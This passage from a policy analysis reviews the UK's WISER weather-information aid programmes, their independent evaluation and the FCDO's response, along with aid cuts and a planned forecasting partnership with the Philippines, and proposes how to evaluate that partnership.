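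WISER's data on resilience had a more general weakness because, according to Conroy and colleagues, the programme collected its baseline data after activities had begun. Other organisations were also usually helping people to prepare for bad weather. The EU, the World Bank and the US aid agency, for example, all supported the regional forum where East African forecasters agree their seasonal outlooks. Some of the £207.5 million in losses would probably have been avoided without WISER, and no known independent study estimates how much.

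In an invented example, a £10 million programme has reported benefits of £70 million, a return of £7 per £1 spent. But 70% of those benefits would have happened without it, perhaps because more people bought phones or another donor was already repairing the radars. Only the other 30%, or £21 million, is due to the programme, which reduces the return to £2.10. If the £70 million also assumed five equal years of benefits, but the service stopped working after two, the programme's benefits would fall to £8.4 million, a return of 84p per £1.

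| Benefits counted | Amount | Return per £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reported | £70 million | £7.00 |
| Only the 30% that would not have happened anyway | £21 million | £2.10 |
| The same 30%, for two years instead of five | £8.4 million | £0.84 |

WISER could have been a good use of money even if most of its reported benefits had other causes. With a reported return of £7 for every £1 spent, a programme breaks even if it caused just 14% or so of those benefits. WISER's value also depends on how long the improvements lasted.

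### What the independent evaluation found

The FCDO originally asked for a study of all five programmes in the table, but Conroy and colleagues, who reported on 15 November 2024, assessed only the closed ones and drew lessons for the rest. Value for money was outside the study's scope, so it did not test the £7 to £26 range. The FCDO published the study in June 2025 on a page titled *Weather and Climate Information Services (WISER)* (2025).

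The team analysed 62 documents and carried out 112 interviews, about a third of them with staff of the FCDO, the Met Office or the organisations that delivered the projects. It surveyed 293 people near Lake Victoria, 134 people in and around the Nairobi settlement of Kibera, and smaller groups in Bangladesh. It also held 20 discussion groups in Kenya. With these methods, the team could find out whether people still used a service and why others had stopped, but it couldn't measure how much money a forecast saved because it had no comparison group. Another limitation is that most of the documents were written by people who had designed or run the projects.

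The evaluators found that weather services in Africa and Asia consistently valued the Met Office's training, and some were still in touch with it years after the funding ended. Projects did better when forecasters designed services with the people who would use them, although this took a lot of time and money. Radio programmes helped farmers and fishing communities make decisions, as did wheat disease warnings in Nepal and Bangladesh. But the evaluators rated the evidence that tailored forecasts led people to protect themselves as only "medium low", and found that forecasts alone did not do enough to make people more resilient.

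#### What lasted and who was left out

Two to four years after funding ended, some weather services still used WISER's tools and some households still used its forecasts. But skills and equipment had declined overall, and the evaluators expected them to decline further without more support. Governments moved trained staff to other jobs and had no budget for maintenance or new training. The evaluators had strong evidence that the closed programmes had not planned from the start for what would happen after they ended. South Asia's regional forecasting forum was meant to rotate between countries, but India kept hosting it because others struggled with the cost.

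The clearest gap was in serving women, although the evaluators had too little data to say how much women had missed out. Two of 16 tools and systems from the South Asian programme specifically addressed gender and social inclusion. However, a pilot in Pakistan chose its communication channels to suit women farmers, and some African radio programmes aired at times that fitted around women's work. National weather services also said they had too little influence over the design of the projects, and interviewees wanted more contact with field staff outside the capitals.

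The evaluators found it very hard to show that forecasts had made households more resilient, so they suggested that WISER drop this goal. The FCDO and the Met Office refused. Their decision is defensible because the spending is meant to help households, but it commits both bodies to measuring whether households benefit.

#### How the FCDO responded

The evaluators made 13 recommendations. In its *Weather and Climate Information Services (WISER)* response, the FCDO agrees with the main ones and answers them in three groups.

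| What the evaluators wanted | What the FCDO promised |
|---|---|
| Links with other FCDO programmes, partners who can reach users, and better communication of results | A joint strategy with the Met Office, closer work with regional bodies and embassies, and economic case studies |
| Plans for when funding ends, earlier involvement of weather services, and attention to local politics | Studies of local institutions and politics, an updated approach to training, and work on lasting sources of funding |
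| Baselines, tracking of users' decisions, and a common set of measures | Common measures broken down by gender, more work on value for money, and a way to evaluate current programmes when they end |

The evaluators asked for a review of the skills the Met Office lacks and suggested a specialist partner on gender. They also warned that the FCDO's reporting system encourages the Met Office to count outputs, such as people trained, instead of what changed as a result. The response does not directly address any of these points, and it sets no dates or budgets. Its most serious omission is baselines, because an evaluation at the end of a programme will have the same problem as the last one if nobody recorded conditions at the beginning.

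### Less aid, and less for climate

The FCDO made these promises as its budget was shrinking. In February 2025 the government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027/28 to pay for defence. The target had already fallen from 0.7% during the pandemic. Total aid will fall from £14.1 billion in 2024 to £9.4 billion in 2028/29, according to *Assessing Value, Ensuring Impact* (2025), a report by the International Development Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise aid.

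The steepest part of the aid cut coincides with the partnership's first year. Aid falls by about £3.1 billion, or 24%, in 2026/27, according to *UK aid spending to 2029* by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the official aid watchdog. In March 2026 the FCDO published its spending plans for the next three years, which at least makes its budgets more predictable.

The government says it will spend about £6 billion on climate aid over three years, having previously promised £11.6 billion over five. The yearly average falls from £2.3 billion to £2 billion, a cut of about 14%. But according to Carbon Brief's *UK is halving its climate finance for developing countries*, £1.7 billion of the new money would not have counted as climate aid before the government changed its accounting rules. Without it, the average is about £1.4 billion a year, a cut of 38%, or around half after adjusting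 for inflation. ICAI points out that climate will still take up about a fifth of all aid, a larger share than before.

WISER's current programmes have a combined budget of only £38.7 million, so the FCDO could easily protect them. But Conroy and colleagues found that earlier budget cuts, along with the pandemic, had delayed WISER projects and reduced what they could do.

### Who might pay for the partnership

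The partnership still has no published budget, but existing programmes could pay for much of the work.

WISER Asia Pacific is the most likely source of funding for the Philippines. It has £18 million to spend by 2029, and three of its first six projects were with South-East Asian countries. WISER already has programmes in the three regions that the FCDO named in June (Africa, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific). This suggests that the partnership may largely be a new direction for existing work, though neither the FCDO nor the Met Office has said so. If it is, the Middle East has the least time, because its WISER programme is due to end in 2026.

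Another possible source of money is the International Science Partnerships Fund, which supports the Met Office's FastNet project AWAKEN and its long-running research in South-East Asia. The fund also pays for Arctic forecasting work with Finland and Canada, according to the Met Office, so it can support science that isn't aid. But research money is better suited to developing a model than to paying for repairs and night shifts in Manila.

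The Philippines looks unlikely to get a large aid budget of its own. From 2028/29, every country with an allocation above £10 million will be fragile, affected by conflict or home to many refugees, according to ICAI. Other funders may help instead. The Met Office's *London Climate Action Week 2026* (2026) reports that its staff made contact with international finance bodies and philanthropies during the week of the launch.

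PAGASA will eventually have to pay the running costs itself, which are mostly salaries. WISER's results faded mainly where governments had no budget for staff and upkeep. The two countries should agree in writing, before any installation, who pays for what in each of the five years after it.

### Britain's motives

The government says openly that it wants the UK to benefit in return. In June the FCDO described the UK as "an investor and partner rather than a donor" and promised to connect British technology with partner countries. Brown said the partnership would position the UK as a global leader. The UK government's *International Climate Finance Strategy 2026* (2026), published the same day, calls work on climate change and nature loss vital to British interests at home and abroad.

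Yvette Cooper had set out the approach in March, when she was foreign secretary. Britain would move "from donor to investor" and provide expertise rather than grants, according to Civil Service World's *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts*. It would build up countries' own systems instead of delivering services for them.

The case for this approach is good in weather forecasting because specialists are scarcer than software, and a national weather service that can run its own models needs less help later. Shared interests may also make the support last longer, since a government that expects to benefit has a reason to continue it. Baroness Chapman, then the development minister, told the International Development Committee that the public supports the aims of development but gets cross when spending doesn't have the promised effect.

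Aid organisations have criticised the wider policy, but none is known to have criticised the forecasting partnership. Bond, the network of British aid organisations, says in *ODA allocations for 2026 onwards show the grim reality of aid cuts* (2026) that the cuts will cause deaths and that women, girls and disabled people will be among those harmed. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, was more hopeful in *UK Aid Cuts Are a Setback While Offering a Reset* (2026). Ian Mitchell of the Center for Global Development emphasised clarity as well as the amount of money in evidence to MPs on 30 June, summarised in *Ian Mitchell Testifies on the UK's International Climate Finance (IDC)* (2026).

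The committee objected to how the FCDO defines value. In 2011 the former aid department defined value for money as getting the most out of each pound for poor people. The FCDO's published guidance refers to value for the British taxpayer and does not mention people in poverty, although an internal guide does. Value for taxpayers and value for poor people often coincide, but international rules require aid's main objective to be the welfare and economic development of poorer countries. If the FCDO counts the partnership as aid, benefits to British companies can only be a by-product.

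The policy may change again. Ed Miliband has since become foreign secretary and said he would put climate and development at the heart of foreign policy. Save the Children welcomed this in *Reduced fiscal effort tall claims UK's international climate finance needs rethink* (2026) but called for action.

No known public statement gives the Philippine government's view of the partnership or of Britain's move from grants to expertise. The nearest evidence comes from Conroy and colleagues' interviews with weather services, which liked working with the Met Office but wanted to be involved earlier and needed continued support at home as well as through regional projects. One person said that underfunded weather services feared losing more money if other departments made better use of their data. These comments support Britain's emphasis on expertise but not the idea that it can replace grants,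 since PAGASA would still need money to replace equipment such as servers even if British experts trained its staff to maintain them.

The choice of model will be a fair test of whether the government is putting Philippine needs ahead of promoting British technology. ECMWF's AIFS suits PAGASA better than the public version of FastNet, so helping PAGASA start with AIFS would suggest that it is. If British specialists offer only FastNet, PAGASA should ask for test results that justify the choice.

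### An evaluation that could settle the question

The FCDO could find out whether the partnership works by measuring separately whether forecasts improve, whether people use them, and whether losses fall. A single total such as £207.5 million does not show which of these went well. For example, if forecasts improve but warnings still arrive late, further funding should go to communication. If people hear the warnings in time and still lose their boats, they may need money or a safe place to keep the boats.

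Forecast quality is the easiest thing to measure, because PAGASA can run the old and new models side by side. To show whether a difference in accuracy mattered, experienced forecasters who have not seen the new model's output could write down the warning they would issue from the old forecasts alone. If their warning matches the one PAGASA issued, the new model did not change the warning that day, even if its forecasts were more accurate.

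Measuring use requires surveying households in coastal towns before the new system starts. Researchers would ask whether people heard about the last typhoon, how many hours' notice they had and what they did. They would repeat the survey soon after each storm, before memories fade, and check some answers against shelter registers and harbour records. Local officials should log when each warning arrived and what they decided.

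PAGASA can't withhold typhoon warnings from some towns for an experiment. But other work, such as training local officials or sending messages that name the streets likely to flood, will probably reach some towns before others anyway. With 60 towns and enough trainers for 20 a year, a lottery could decide the order. Researchers could then compare trained towns with towns still waiting, in the same storm. The trial in Telangana, which randomly assigned forecasts to villages, shows that this design is practical.

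Suppose the average household in both groups lost £100 in a storm before the project. In a similar storm a year later, the average household loses £60 in the trained towns and £80 in the waiting towns. Losses fell by £20 without the training, perhaps because people had rebuilt with stronger roofs, so the training saved £20 per household. A before-and-after comparison of the trained towns alone would overstate the saving as £40.

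Losses will still be the hardest to measure. Storms differ, and typhoons may miss most of the 60 towns for years. The researchers would need to compare places with similar winds and flooding, and combine several seasons. Deaths are too rare in most storms to show a clear effect, so the study should also count more common losses, such as damaged boats and lost livestock. Reporting a range that reflects the uncertainty, even a wide one, would be more useful than reporting another precise total.

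The lottery can measure only the benefit of training and messages, because a better national forecast reaches every town at once. To estimate the model's own benefit, researchers would have to combine data on the warnings it changed with the survey results on how people respond to extra notice. That estimate would be less certain, and the evaluators should report it separately.

Someone other than the FCDO and the Met Office should run the study and publish the plan before seeing any results. The study should count PAGASA's staff time as a cost, as well as British spending. The researchers should also return two years after the funding ends, because some of WISER's results had begun to fade by that point. Conroy and colleagues proposed following people over time at low cost by surveying about 100 households at each of five to ten sites every six months and replacing a fifth of the households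 each time.

Funding for evaluation needs to be protected from the start. The International Development Committee found that earlier aid cuts had led teams to drop monitoring and evaluation so that they could keep delivering services, and it called for a protected budget. The WISER evaluation had a maximum budget of £300,000, about 0.6% of the £49.8 million budgeted for the programmes it assessed. A study with repeated household surveys would cost more. The first survey would have to take place before the new system arrives, because that baseline can't be collected later, although PAGASA can reconstruct its past forecast errors from its records at any time.
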